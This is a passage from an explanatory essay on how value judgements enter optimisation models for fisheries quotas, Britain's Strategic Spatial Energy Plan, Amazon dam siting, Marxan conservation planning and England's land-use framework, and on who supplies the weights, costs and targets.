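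The rule was meant to protect the worst-off group, but it favoured the commercial side. This is probably because the commercial groups put far more weight on commercial profit than the others did, so they had the most to lose from anyone else's plan. Dowling and colleagues don't report how much the losing groups gave up. The losses may have been small, since the groups' weights on most individual objectives were fairly similar.

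How the researchers grouped people also mattered. The average gave the group of seven managers the same weight as the group of 57 commercial fishers. People who both fished and owned quota counted in two groups. Splitting a group into two identical ones would raise its share of the average but leave the minimum unchanged.

### How ecology came first and scored zero

The working group also proposed giving charter boats their own catch limit. When both limits could vary and the average rule was used to select the best option, the catch of red-throat emperor rose about twentyfold, to around 6,000 tonnes a year. The indicators for commercial and charter profit reached their best levels. Those for threatened species and for wider ecological risk fell to zero, the worst possible score, because both depended on how much fishing took place.

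Yet all eight groups had given ecology more weight than anything else. Part of the explanation is that the ecological weight was spread over eight indicators. The two that fell to zero had only 4% to 11% of the total published weight between them, depending on the group, so gains elsewhere in the weighted sum could easily make up for losing both.

Willingness to comply was the only indicator in its category, so it received the category's full weight, 23% to 32% of the total, and was the heaviest indicator for every group. The researchers had no direct measure of it, so they calculated it partly from the number of separate catch limits and partly from how close the total catch came to 4,500 tonnes, a figure they assumed. Closeness to that figure made up 60% of the indicator, which gave it a weight of about 0.16 for commercial fishers, compared with 0.06 for commercial profit. Nobody in the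 survey asked for this weighting, which resulted from how the objectives were grouped and how the researchers built one indicator.

Other indicators contained similar judgements. The indicator for fairness between commercial, charter and recreational fishing measured how closely each sector kept to a fixed share of the catch, such as 85% of the coral trout for commercial boats. An angler who gave fairness a high weight because they thought anglers deserved more fish would have been supporting the existing split. In the model, Indigenous benefits also rose and fell with commercial profit, an assumption the researchers themselves call "a gross oversimplification".

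The simulation also had technical limits. The researchers used earlier assessments to set its stock levels and trends, but did not fit the simulation to data. It assumed that managers know the exact size of the stock and that boats catch exactly what they are allowed. It also optimised each year separately, so the recommended catches swung up and down. In practice, crews would struggle to catch 20 times as much emperor without also catching more of everything else.

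As a check, the project used multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods that score options against several explicitly weighted objectives. The scores came from the judgement of people who knew the fishery. They expected the separate charter limit to worsen 3 of the 21 objectives, while the simulation projected 11. They also expected a slight improvement for threatened species, while the simulation projected a large deterioration. Dowling and colleagues conclude that there is no way to determine which forecast is right, and that the simulation is "not ready to be used for management advice".

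Queensland's government adopted a simpler harvest strategy, which puts the state of the stock above the other objectives and aims to keep stocks at 60% of their unfished weight. According to Dowling and colleagues, the government chose it because it needed a strategy sooner than the project could deliver one and wanted consistency across its fisheries. They also say that ranking the objectives was more practical than weighting them, and that managers had few ways to influence the social and economic objectives.

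The 60% target also affects who gets the fish. By traditional estimates, a stock gives its largest sustainable catch at about 40% of its unfished weight and its largest profit at 48%, so a 60% target leaves more fish in the water than either. Dowling and colleagues note that this may favour recreational and Indigenous fishers over commercial ones, and that it rules out some catches that would earn the commercial fleet more. The state had chosen the target before the survey began, and the working group's first objective already included it, so stakeholders could say how much that objective mattered to them but could not choose the number.

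### When do different weights change the answer?

An earlier study of Queensland's trawl fishery, which Dowling and colleagues summarise, found wider disagreement than there was on the reef. Between interest groups, the weight on economic outcomes differed about fourfold, the weight on social outcomes twofold, and the weight on environmental outcomes a little less than twofold. On the reef, the largest economic weight was about 2.5 times the smallest, and the largest ecological weight about 1.6 times. In both fisheries, people disagreed more about the importance of economic outcomes than about that of the environment.

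The European project MEFEPO found a similar division between industry and environmental groups. For *Development and selection of operational management strategies to achieve policy objectives* (2011), Piet, Röckmann and colleagues collected weights from 19 people, mostly at a workshop in Dublin: six officials, eight people from the fishing industry, and five from environmental groups or elsewhere. Industry gave economic goals more weight than ecological ones, while the environmental groups put ecology first. The officials' weights were closest to the overall average, although they gave social goals less weight than the others did.

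No group put social goals first. Piet and colleagues suggest that these goals may have been described unclearly and that nobody was there to argue for them. Industry had an obvious interest in profit and the environmental groups in ecology, but no group represented fishing communities as such. The project invited people its partners considered important, so the sample can't show what Europeans in general, or even most fishers, would have said.

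When Piet and colleagues applied each group's weights to four or five broad policies in three sea regions, the differences between groups did not change which policy ranked first in any region. That policy was maximum sustainable yield in the North Sea, a minimum environmental standard in the waters west of Britain and Ireland, and maximum profit further south. Maximising employment came last in both regions where the researchers tested it. In the waters west of Britain and Ireland, it improved only employment, much like the third row of the bay's table.

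This agreement is weaker evidence of consensus than it looks, because the policies were so crude and so far apart that modest differences in weights could not change which one won. In the bay, plan B also won over a wide range of weights because there were only three plans to choose from. A quota can be any number of tonnes, so even a small difference in weights can change it. Piet and colleagues also found that the preferred policy for the North Sea depended on the assumptions modellers used to calculate the indicators, but not on the differences between stakeholders.

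### Learning a quota by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is another way to find a control rule. The simulated fishery described earlier, where the reward is the catch alone, comes from a 2021 paper by Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, which Chapman and colleagues summarise. The program observes only the size of the stock (the state) and sets a quota anywhere from zero to twice the largest stock the environment can support.

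Rewarding a program only for catch can make catches swing sharply from year to year, which few fishing towns would welcome. Suppose the bay's stock grows to 6,000 tonnes before the season. To land the most fish in the long run, the boats should take 1,000 tonnes and leave 5,000 to breed. If a bad year leaves only 5,200 tonnes, they should take 200, and at 5,000 or below they should stay in port. A program that values future catches almost as much as present ones should learn something close to this rule. It gets about the same reward for 1,000 tonnes one year and nothing the next as for 500 tonnes in both years.

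A designer can change this by subtracting a penalty from the reward when the quota changes sharply from one year to the next. Work would be steadier and the total catch somewhat smaller. If each tonne left in the sea earned 0.08 of the reward for a tonne landed, the best stock to leave behind would rise from 5,000 to 6,000 tonnes. This is the same target as maximum economic yield, although the reward contains no prices or costs. The size of the penalty and the 0.08 weight are both value judgements, which the program would apply without any sign that somebody had made them.

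Changing the state can alter the quota too. Chapman and colleagues point out that the designer could model the stock as part of a wider ecosystem, or replace the yearly quota with closures that vary by time and place. But extra information helps only with the goals in the reward. If the New England herring fishery used a program rewarded for catch alone, data on tuna numbers would help it predict the herring stock but would not make it leave any herring for the tuna. Similarly, in later work from Boettiger's research group, data on average fish weight helped with one goal but not another.

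Chapman and colleagues call the choice of what to include in the simulated fishery "world-making" power, because people may come to accept the model's version of the fishery as the only one. They also worry that if a stock collapses after managers follow a learned rule, it will be unclear who is responsible, especially when a private company built the program. Anyone can plot a rule based on one stock as a line on a graph and see when it closes the fishery, but when the rule also depends on other species, prices and the weather, a crew whose quota has just fallen may be unable to find out why.

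## Whose priorities shape national energy plans?

Energy planners usually give their models a single objective, to keep costs down. A least-cost model searches for the cheapest mix of power stations, storage and cables that can meet a country's demand over several decades. The Great Barrier Reef researchers gave weights to ecology and fairness, though the results were odd. A least-cost model has no such weights, so anything people want besides cheap energy has to enter in some other way.

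### What the model minimises

The model calculates how much of each technology to build, where and when to build it, and how to run it from hour to hour. It minimizes the total cost of building and financing the plant, maintaining it, and running it. The plan must also match supply to demand, stay within the capacity of power lines and a limit on emissions, and include spare plant in case a large power station fails.

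Such models usually spread the price of a new plant over equal yearly payments, as a mortgage does. A £1bn plant that lasts 30 years costs £58m a year at an interest rate of 4%, and £89m at 8%. Wind farms and nuclear stations are expensive to build and cheap to run, whereas much of the cost of a gas-fired station is fuel. A higher rate therefore shifts the plan towards gas, unless the emissions limit prevents it.

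Other values can enter as constraints, prices or later checks. Suppose a government wants to keep wind turbines out of a scenic valley. It can ban them there, which is a constraint. It can add £2m to the cost of each turbine in the valley, which is a price, and the model will then place turbines there only if the site is still cheap enough. Or it can leave the scenery out of the model and check the map afterwards, in which case the valley is protected only if someone with the power to change the plan objects.

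NESO's model of Great Britain must meet all electricity demand when it plans what to build. Hydrogen has no national standard for security of supply yet, so NESO puts a price on each unit of unmet hydrogen demand, and the plan can include a shortage if preventing it would cost more than the penalty.

Adding up costs for the whole country hides who bears them. If moving wind farms from one region to another saves £100m, the model moves them, even if one region gets all the turbines and the whole country shares the saving. The model could have planned new power stations in Britain and abroad together, but NESO's *Strategic Spatial Energy Plan Methodology appendices* (2025) explain that Britain might then have paid most of the costs of a system that was better overall. Partly for this reason, and partly to save computing time, NESO fixed the foreign plans in advance. The model has no similar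 protection for regions within Britain.

### Who supplies the numbers?

Readers can trace most of these judgements to somebody using the published method for Great Britain's Strategic Spatial Energy Plan, which covers 2030 to 2050. To prepare the plan, NESO runs PLEXOS, a conventional optimiser that simulates the energy market, with the country divided into 17 zones.

| Judgement | How it affects the plan | Who makes it |
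|---|---|---|
| What each technology will cost | Part of the total to minimise | Energy ministry |
| How fast each technology can grow | Constraint | Energy ministry |
| How much energy people will use | Constraint | Energy ministry |
| How much to cut emissions | Constraint | Governments and Parliament |
| How much spare capacity to keep | Constraint | NESO, working to a government standard |
| Where nobody may build | Limit on capacity in each zone | NESO, with expert groups |
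| How sensitive a site may be | Limit on capacity in each zone | NESO, with expert groups |
| Which pathways to offer | Selection after the modelling | NESO, with government committees |
| Which pathway becomes the draft plan | Final choice | Energy Secretary |

Where the ministry, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, has no figure, NESO can use its own, but only with the ministry's agreement. Some of these figures are partly guesses. According to NESO's *Strategic Spatial Energy Plan (SSEP) FAQs*, the ministry's assumptions for small nuclear reactors, which are not yet proven at scale, cover the cost of the first reactor, the cost of the next, and how quickly later ones get cheaper. An optimistic guess will tend to put more reactors in the plan.

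In December 2025 the government sent NESO a letter, *Strategic Spatial Energy Plan (SSEP)* (2025), extending the plan's timetable so that the model could use updated cost and demand data. The final plan had been due at the end of 2026 and is now expected in autumn 2027, but New Power's *New generation cost data delays NESO spatial plans* reported that even this date depends on when the Energy Secretary picks a pathway.

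NESO runs its model repeatedly with different inputs and counts how often each part of the plan reappears. If a particular nuclear station appears in 8 runs out of 10, it scores 80% for robustness. But NESO first discards runs whose assumptions it considers too extreme, a choice it calls "inherently subjective". If it discarded the two runs without the station, the score would rise to 100%.

NESO also agreed with the UK government and the regulator, Ofgem, which technologies the model may place on the map. Tidal power is not on the list, because forecasts of its growth are small and its costs vary too much between projects. The model includes tidal power only as a fixed forecast, so it cannot add more, even if people would be willing to pay extra for a predictable source of power.

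### How a score on a map becomes a limit

Alongside the cost model, NESO runs a "spatial evaluation", which uses mapping software to work out where each technology could go. It first removes places where physical conditions, the law or existing uses rule a technology out. NESO then estimates how many gigawatts would fit in the remaining area and enters the figure in the cost model as a limit for each zone.

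In the remaining areas of land and sea, NESO scores each sensitive feature, such as a habitat or a fishing ground, on how important it is and how badly the technology would affect it. It scores useful features, such as strong wind or a nearby road, on how much they would raise output or reduce costs. The software combines the scores across a grid of hexagons. NESO then sets a threshold, removes the hexagons that fail it, and gives the cost model a new, lower limit for each zone.

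Suppose the model has to place 10 GW of new onshore wind. Each gigawatt costs £1bn in a windy zone and £1.3bn in a calmer one, where it takes more turbines to produce the same electricity. The windy zone has room for 12 GW, so the model builds everything there for £10bn. If the threshold cuts that room to 6 GW, the model moves 4 GW to the calmer zone and the total rises to £11.2bn. Keeping those 4 GW off the more sensitive land therefore costs £1.2bn, or £300m per gigawatt. If the threshold had left room for 11 GW, the scores would not have affected the plan.

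The scores therefore affect the plan only when they lower a limit enough to constrain the model. Once a site passes the threshold, its score has no further effect. The cost model treats a hexagon that barely passed the same as one with nothing worth protecting, and it would not select the second if that cost even £1 more.

NESO varies the threshold and reruns the cost model to see how much each change costs. This is a sensible use of the method because it shows decision-makers roughly how much money it takes to spare sensitive land. But each pathway needs a threshold, and whoever sets it settles one of the largest trade-offs in the plan, even though NESO writes that it will identify trade-offs without recommending solutions.

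NESO calls its scoring method "modified multi-criteria analysis". It considered five methods, including full multi-criteria decision analysis, in which stakeholders and experts agree explicit weights. NESO rated that method as more robust and recommended it in theory, but found that it would take too much time and too many people. It identified the simpler method's main weakness as a "lack of transparency around weighting". NESO's modifications were to document the method thoroughly, define the criteria clearly and involve stakeholders in the scoring.

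A method without stated weights can still favour some concerns over others. If several maps represent the same concern, adding up their scores can count it several times. Results on the reef similarly depended on how researchers had grouped the objectives. NESO has kept the option of multiplying some scores to correct for repeated counting, and such a multiplier is effectively a weight. A concern that nobody has mapped consistently across the country may get no score, although NESO can still show it as background information.

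Four expert working groups, covering the environment, planning on land, planning at sea and the energy industry, helped to choose the method, the maps and the scores. They sent in 1,655 comments, according to NESO's *Strategic Spatial Energy Plan (SSEP) Spatial evaluation feedback summary* (2025). Their advice also persuaded NESO not to add protective buffers around sensitive sites unless policy or legal guidance clearly supported them. This keeps NESO from inventing its own rules, but it also means that how much protection a site gets depends on existing policy.

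NESO uses explicit weights only as a last resort. After the modelling, it compares the results on four "pillars": cost, environment, society and other uses of land and sea. The best result on each pillar scores 100 and the worst scores 0. If reviewers think a result could be built without unacceptable effects on any pillar, NESO applies no weights. If not, it may ask how much the difference between best and worst matters on each pillar and use the answers as weights, a procedure known as swing weighting. Because the answers refer to a definite range, this avoids the confusion between importance and exchange rates described earlier. But if NESO never needs the weights, nobody will have stated how much cost should count against landscape or wildlife.

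### What can a survey answer change?

NESO has carried out two opinion surveys of more than 9,000 people across Great Britain, held 40 focus groups to explore the results, and set up 14 forums for interest groups. The first survey asked people how to balance financial cost, environmental harm, economic opportunities and benefits to local communities. NESO planned to combine the answers with population data to estimate opinion in smaller areas.

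NESO can use these answers in the plan in three ways. It can adjust the spatial evaluation's scores for society, which cover matters such as health, jobs, recreation and the view. It can also lay the answers over the finished maps as background, and use them to judge how acceptable each pathway would be.

Only the first route can change what the optimiser does. Suppose people in one region say they would accept higher bills to keep turbines away from their homes. If NESO raises the score for visual harm there, some land may fail the threshold and the model may place turbines elsewhere. If NESO only adds the answers to a map, the model's result stays the same until somebody decides to change it. The methodology includes no formula for turning an answer into a score. According to the methodology, the "core modelling and inputs" will remain the driving force, and the overlays are context. NESO's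 later statement that the surveys will "contribute to the modelling at the heart" of the plan may therefore be true, but it gives little indication of how much they contribute.

The order of events probably also limited their effect. Three of the expert groups started work in May 2024, and the industry group followed in November. By November 2025, NESO was describing the spatial evaluation framework as final. Two months later, NESO (2026) was still trying to set up the working group meant to bring together the societal forums, and nine organisations had shown interest. NESO had completed its first survey and some focus groups by May 2025, so public opinion was available while the experts were working on the scores. But no equivalent group was in place to debate how those opinions should affect the scores.

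### Six pathways and one choice

Early in 2026, NESO cut a long list of possible pathways to six, according to its *Strategic Spatial Energy Plan (SSEP) External Governance Quarterly Summary* (2026). Government committees and analysts then commented on them. NESO appraised the drafts twice that spring and remodelled parts of them to reduce risks, according to the *External Governance Quarterly Summary* for April to June.

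In March, before the list was cut, NESO asked its industry working group which themes the pathways should follow. Scottish Renewables' *SR Response* (2026) describes a joint reply with another trade body, RenewableUK. The reply may not have changed anything, but most of the public has had no comparable chance to say which kinds of pathway NESO should explore.

NESO planned to send a confidential report on the six pathways to the Energy Secretary in the summer of 2026. Separate reports cover the pathways' environmental effects and what stakeholders said. A public consultation in early 2027 will cover only the chosen pathway. NESO says that the three governments set this sequence when they commissioned the plan, and that only they can change it.

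The government appears not to have announced a choice by early December 2026. The decision now falls to Miatta Fahnbulleh, who became Energy Secretary after the plan was commissioned. In October the chair of the Commons energy committee, Esterson (2026), asked her what the government meant by its promise to reform the "complex web of institutions" that governs the energy system. The plan should be updated every three years, and that reform could change who makes these judgements in the next update.

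People who respond to the consultation will receive information about the chosen pathway and the evidence for it. To judge that choice, they would also need to know what the other five pathways offered. The 2025 methodology provides for a published environmental report that compares the options, so some of this information should become public. But readers may learn that a rejected pathway would have spared more habitat without learning how much more it would have cost.

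NESO intends to use AI to sort and summarise consultation responses, though its methodology appendices don't specify what kind. Staff will read every original response as well as the summaries, and NESO says the AI will make no decisions. The tool could affect which themes staff notice first, but the choice of which pathway to consult on has far more influence over the plan.

### Objections, and NESO's answers

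NESO reports that 42% of respondents to its draft method found it appropriate and able to meet the plan's requirements. Some of the others thought it relied too heavily on economic modelling. They wanted equal consideration for every pillar and more attention to future consumers' needs. Some pointed out that PLEXOS finds the cheapest system without counting wider economic benefits, and others wanted NESO to seek high-value energy sources instead of low-cost ones.

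NESO agrees that PLEXOS evaluates only the costs of the energy system. It says the spatial evaluation covers the rest, and that checking each pathway against every pillar will keep the effects within acceptable limits. These checks are a safeguard, but they don't treat the pillars equally, because the optimiser minimises cost while effects on wildlife and communities only have to stay within set limits.

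The model also leaves out some costs that fall on particular places. It excludes the cost of compensating for environmental damage because NESO says it has no suitable national data. If a project destroys ancient woodland and has to pay for new planting, the site looks cheaper in the model than it would be in practice. NESO mentions such problems in its report to the Energy Secretary where stakeholders have been able to give guidance, but these warnings cannot change which site the optimiser picks.

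NESO says that "no single group has had more influence than others". It says that different groups affected different parts of the work, and that it weighed comments by their relevance and evidence, not by who made them. This rule is fair for questions of fact, such as whether a cable can cross a stretch of seabed, but it works less well for questions of value, because a resident who would rather pay more than lose a view has a preference to report, not evidence. The rule also favours organisations that can afford to produce studies.

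The published record gives the number of comments but not how far each group's comments changed the scores or the pathways, so it is not enough to confirm NESO's claim. Most respondents preferred a version of the model that would choose sites for all new data centres in one of its scenarios, but NESO let the model place only 1 to 2 GW of them because NESO lacked reliable data to do more. The decision was NESO's, though it may well have been right, and respondents had acknowledged the uncertainty. NESO's claim also covers only stakeholder groups. The ministry has more influence than any of them, because it supplies the costs, demand forecasts and build rates, and its Secretary of State makes the final choice.

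### Planning Amazon dams for several goals at once

An energy plan can have more than one objective. Flecker and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing adverse impacts of Amazon hydropower expansion*, studied about 350 sites where governments and companies have proposed dams. They looked for sets of dams that would produce a given amount of electricity with as little harm as possible to river flow, the connections between rivers, the sediment rivers carry, fish diversity, and the climate, which reservoirs affect by emitting greenhouse gases.

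With 350 sites, there are more than 10¹⁰⁵ possible sets of dams. The researchers used a conventional optimiser that works through the tributaries separately, listing combinations of dams for each and keeping only the Pareto-optimal ones. Where two tributaries meet, it merges their lists and again keeps only the Pareto-optimal combinations. Rounding the figures keeps the lists to a manageable length but introduces a small, known error.

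The program produces a large set of plans that are Pareto-optimal or close to it, without requiring anyone to supply weights. For a given amount of electricity, a planner can see how much sediment they would have to give up to get more fish. NESO's model can show a similar trade-off only between cost and a combined score for sensitive land, and only when NESO reruns it with another threshold.

Flecker and colleagues found that sets of dams chosen to limit one kind of harm could perform poorly on others. A dam in the Andes may flood little forest and so release little methane, but it can trap sediment that would otherwise have fertilised floodplains far downstream. A lowland dam may trap less sediment but flood a much larger area. A planner who looked only at greenhouse gases would tend to choose sites in the mountains, and the floodplains would receive less sediment. Flecker and colleagues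 also found that building dams one at a time, without a plan for the whole basin, had already caused damage that a better choice of sites could have avoided while generating the same electricity.

The researchers still made value judgements when they chose what to measure. None of the five environmental objectives counts the people a reservoir would displace, and construction cost isn't an objective either. A plan that looks excellent on their graphs could therefore be unaffordable, or could flood a village that a slightly lower-scoring plan would spare.

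Flecker and colleagues present their method as a model for other river basins that several countries share, but they don't report that any government has used it to choose dams. Their best plans need Brazil, Peru, Bolivia and their neighbours to cooperate, since protecting the basin with the least sacrifice may require one country to give up a dam and another to build one. No single authority picks dam sites for the whole Amazon, and a country asked to give up its dam would want to know what it would get in return.

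## Whose priorities decide where land is farmed, built on or protected?

Conservation planners often decide first how much nature to protect, then look for the places where protecting it will burden other people least. Many use Marxan, the free conventional optimiser mentioned earlier. The managers of the Great Barrier Reef part-funded its development for their rezoning of the reef in 2003–04, and planners have since used it worldwide, on land and at sea. In the *Marxan User Manual*, Serra-Sogas, Kockel and colleagues (2020) call it the most widely used tool of its kind.

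### What Marxan adds up

The planner divides the region into units, such as the squares of the bay, and gives each one a cost. The planner also sets a target for each species or habitat, such as 30% of the seagrass. Marxan then looks for the set of squares with the lowest score:

score = cost of the chosen squares + *b* × length of the reserve's boundary + penalties for missed targets

The number *b* controls how strongly the program favours compact reserves over scattered ones. Each penalty grows with the shortfall, and the planner multiplies it by a factor chosen for the species concerned.

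Serra-Sogas and colleagues illustrate the calculation with three species, each needing protection in at least one place. Each square has a cost of 1, each exposed side of a square adds 1 to the boundary, *b* is 1, and leaving out a species adds a penalty of 10.

| Reserve | Cost of squares | Boundary | Species left out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 11 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 18 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 | **8** |

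Marxan picks reserve 3. If its owner refuses to sell, Marxan picks reserve 1, which scores 11 against reserve 2's 18 (lower is better). But if the planner had set the penalty at 2 instead of 10, reserve 2 would score 10, and Marxan would pick it and leave one species unprotected. The target is the same in both cases, but Marxan doesn't treat it as a true constraint, because a large enough saving can outweigh any penalty. Here the program protects the last species only if the penalty is above 3.

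The boundary multiplier can affect who loses fishing grounds. A high *b* might put the whole reserve in front of one fishing village, while a low one might spread the closures along the coast. Like a weight, *b* is hard to interpret without knowing the scales of the other terms. If the highest cost of any square is 100 and typical boundary values are around 1,000, the manual suggests starting with *b* at 0.01.

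Marxan usually searches the possible reserves by simulated annealing, which changes the selection of squares at random and sometimes accepts a worse selection early on to avoid getting stuck. Repeated runs give different good answers, so planners count how often each square appears. All the runs use the same costs and targets, so the count can't show whether those were fair, even when a square looks essential because it was chosen in 95 runs out of 100.

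Marxan at least makes planners state their targets. A chapter in Esri's *Ocean Solutions, Earth Solutions* attributes part of the software's success to this requirement, because planners can otherwise put off a politically charged decision. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Guidance on incorporating economic use information into Marine Protected Area network design* tells planners to identify ecological needs first, then use economic information to meet them cost-effectively. With this order, a fisher's losses can change which squares planners close but not how much seagrass they protect.

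### Whose losses count as a cost?

The cost of a square can be its purchase price, the expense of managing it, or the income people lose when it closes. Whoever chooses the measure decides whose losses the program minimizes. Suppose the authority in the bay must protect one of two squares that contain the same amount of seagrass.

| Measure of cost | North square | South square | Square Marxan would close |
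|---|---|---|---|
| Trawlers' yearly income | £50,000 | £10,000 | South |
| Families who gather shellfish to eat | 5 | 60 | North |
| Area | 1 km² | 1 km² | Either |

If cost is measured as trawler income, Marxan selects the south square for closure and 60 families lose a source of food. Sales records will include the trawlers' catch but not the families' shellfish, which nobody sells.

Planners who lack good cost data use substitutes. Marxan Solutions, the software's website, suggests distance from ports or roads, since longer journeys cost more. Researchers estimating fishers' losses in places with few records have instead assumed that the most accessible grounds are worth the most, so closing them costs more. Both assumptions can be reasonable, because a distant reserve is expensive to patrol and a nearby one takes away convenient fishing, but they rank near and distant areas in opposite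 order of cost.

Planners on the coast of British Columbia faced these choices in 2013. The Marine Plan Partnership (MaPP), run by the province and First Nations, had ecological data from an earlier project, the BC Marine Conservation Analysis. MaPP drafted a set of costs for Marxan covering tenures (official permissions to use an area), industrial sites and shipping, and asked for advice from PacMARA, a charity that trains people to use the software. PacMARA's *Comments and Recommendations for Socio-Economic Data Inclusion in MaPP's Marxan Analyses* (2013) strongly recommended adding commercial, recreational and traditional fishing, and also suggested tourism and First Nations' traditional uses.

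Marxan can disadvantage a group that planners leave out. PacMARA noticed that most of the draft costs lay near the coast, so the program would tend to put reserves offshore, where the recorded costs were close to zero. A crew that fished there could have lost its grounds because nobody had entered its catch. PacMARA suggested giving every unit a minimum cost and running Marxan with and without the cost data. If the number of runs that selected a unit changed by more than 50 out of 100, the incomplete costs were strongly affecting its selection.

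In its draft, MaPP preferred to lay human activities over the finished map, much as NESO does with some of its survey answers. Fishers can then point out conflicts without handing over data on their best grounds. PacMARA warned that the results would probably be less balanced and less equitable, because Marxan would already have selected squares without using data on those activities. PacMARA was commenting on a draft, so its advice shows how easily a group can be left out of the calculation, but not who lost in the final plan.

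Even with complete data, planners have to combine the costs of different uses. PacMARA pointed out that without weights, recreational kayaking counts the same as tanker traffic. It advised adding the costs of similar uses, but combining those of very different uses by taking the square root of the sum of their squared costs. Suppose one map square has a fishing cost of 3 and a tourism cost of 4, and another has a fishing cost of 6. Simple addition gives the first square a total of 7, so Marxan would tend to select the second for closure. The square-root rule gives the first a total of 5, so Marxan would tend to select that one instead. Under this rule, fishers and tour operators count for less when they share a square than when they use separate ones.

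PacMARA also warned that the word "costs" can insult people who value their activities. A later version of the software, Marxan with Zones, lets planners set targets for such activities. A planner could require 80% of the fishing grounds to stay in a fishing zone, so that the crews' interests are represented by a target, as the seagrass is. But when PacMARA (2016) reviewed the research on using social and economic data to plan marine reserves, it found many suggested practices and little agreement on which was best.

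### A reward for saving species

Standard Marxan selects one network of sites from a fixed map, unlike CAPTAIN, the reinforcement-learning system described earlier. CAPTAIN's developers reported in 2022 that it met conservation targets more reliably than Marxan. That is a good reason to use CAPTAIN where the aim is to save species, but it doesn't show whether people who fish or farm there would accept the sites it selects.

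CAPTAIN's reward contains the value judgements that Marxan's targets and penalties contain. Suppose one reserve would save ten species of snail, and another would save a single species of turtle that local people consider sacred. A reward of one point per surviving species favours the snails. To favour the turtle, the designer would have to know that it was sacred and make it worth more than ten points.

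A crew that loses its fishing grounds under a Marxan plan can ask what cost the planner entered, change it and rerun the program. With CAPTAIN, changing the reward would generally require retraining the program, and the new map could be as hard to question as the learned quotas that Chapman and colleagues discuss.

### Eleven people and 2,419 maps

Planners can also compute the trade-offs first and ask people for weights afterwards. Researchers tried this in the Lossa River Basin, a largely agricultural area of about 14,000 hectares in central Germany. They divided it into 243 patches and used evolutionary search to assign each patch one of four kinds of land management, ranging from intensive farming to farming with less fertiliser and more hedgerows. Farmers, conservationists and officials had helped describe these options at a workshop, but the researchers set the objectives: farm income,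 water quality, river flow in dry periods, and habitat for 15 threatened bird species. The search found 2,419 Pareto-optimal plans.

In early 2019 the researchers interviewed 11 local experts for up to two hours each. They showed the experts how the objectives conflicted and asked them to compare the objectives in pairs. They then applied the weights from these comparisons to the scaled results of every plan.

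| Background | People | Farm income | Water quality | River flow | Birds | Plan selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 3 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 | Mixed |
| Landscape planning | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Mixed |
| Nature conservation | 4 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.32 | Low-intensity |
| Water | 2 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.28 | Low-intensity |
| Forestry | 1 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.41 | Low-intensity |

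The low-intensity plan would cut the nitrate leaving the basin by 24% and farm income by 39%. The mixed plan would cut nitrate by 10% and income by 13%. The plans differ much less on bird habitat, which would increase by 29% under the low-intensity plan and 25% under the mixed one.

When the researchers combined all 11 people's answers, the result was the low-intensity plan, which cost farms 39% of their income. Averaging the five groups instead led to an intermediate plan that cost farms 28%. The difference is worth about €387,000 a year to the farms, although both results came from the same answers. Some of the difference may come from the arithmetic, because the researchers used a different type of average in each case.

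Even the farmers' own weights selected a plan that would cost farms 13% of their income. The farmers said they would accept lower yields in return for compensation, and the model left out subsidies for greener farming. The questions may also have contributed to this result, because people rated how much more important one objective was than another, and the researchers used those ratings as exchange rates in a weighted sum. Munda and Nardo warned about this confusion. The interviewees could revise their weights, but the researchers didn't show them the plans those weights selected. The answers of 11 invited experts also can't show what the basin's residents want.

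Residents did take part in a similar exercise in Papua, Indonesia, described in *Developing an objectives hierarchy for multicriteria decisions on land use options*. The researchers combined residents' preferences with those of developers and conservation professionals, and intended the results for use in a real plan. But the land was already a forestry concession, so the residents were weighing options within a use someone else had chosen.

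### England's map of possible change

The *Land Use Consultation Analytical Annex* (2025) from Defra, the ministry for the environment and farming, describes the model behind England's national land-use policy, which is a simulation rather than an optimiser. Defra sets national targets, such as raising tree cover to 16.5% of England by 2050, and the model changes the use of land until it meets them. It favours land that physically suits the new use, respects planning and environmental protections, and makes part of the choice at random because nobody knows exactly where change will happen. Defra presents the results as places where change might occur, not as instructions.

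Value judgements still affect the map. Defra ran the model once with changes on the land best suited to them and once with changes where they would displace the least valuable food production. The maps differed even though the targets were the same. Defra also had to choose how to measure food production. Its maps of current production use calories, so a field of wheat will usually count for more than a field of lettuce.

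The wording of a target also affected how much land Defra allotted to it. The law requires England to create or restore more than 500,000 hectares of wildlife habitat, and Defra could enter that area directly. Other targets, such as cutting farm pollution in rivers by 40%, specify a result rather than an area. Defra assumed that these needed no extra land, and acknowledged that its total might therefore be too low.

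*The Land Use Framework for England*, which the UK Government published in March 2026, uses updated analysis. When the modellers added targets for water quality and wildlife, more of the modelled land use change moved to the east of England, where fertiliser and soil from intensive farms wash into rivers.

The government concludes that England has enough land for all its aims. By 2050, it expects 788,000 hectares to change use mainly for nature and the climate. Another 480,000 hectares would still mostly produce food, with additions such as trees or field margins. Urban growth would take 168,000 hectares, and wind and solar power would take 155,000. In the foreword, the environment secretary writes that homes, food, nature and energy "are not competing demands".

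That conclusion depends on farms producing more from the land they keep. Defra's 2025 analysis estimated that output would have to grow by 0.5% a year, or about 13% over 25 years, to make up for the lost land. Its market model projected 0.7% a year, but the calculation did not explicitly allow for more extreme weather. The National Farmers' Union told the government that yields might fall instead. *A Land Use Framework for England* (Brodie, 2026) describes research for the countryside charity CPRE that began from the opposite premise, that there isn't enough land to do everything needed.

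If yields are lower than expected, somebody will have to choose between the aims. The framework offers four principles: use land for several purposes at once, put each use in the right place, plan for future conditions, and adapt to new evidence. None of them specifies how much habitat or food a given number of homes is worth.

### National priorities and local losses

The Centre for Rural Policy Research's *Summary Response to the UK Government's Consultation on the Land Use Framework* (2025) objects that Defra's approach, which protects the best farmland nationally, would concentrate losses in regions with poorer land. For example, if a country had to take 20 fields out of farming and all its best fields were in one region, the other regions would lose all 20. The centre, which is part of the University of Exeter in the South West, expects its own region to lose more farmland than the South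 East. It recommends protecting a share of the good farmland within each region instead. This would spread the losses more evenly, though the country might give up some better fields to keep worse ones.

The centre also noted that the government had promised to design the policy with farmers, but that the technical annex didn't mention doing so. The government has since promised to publish regional figures for the changes needed to meet its environmental, climate and food aims.

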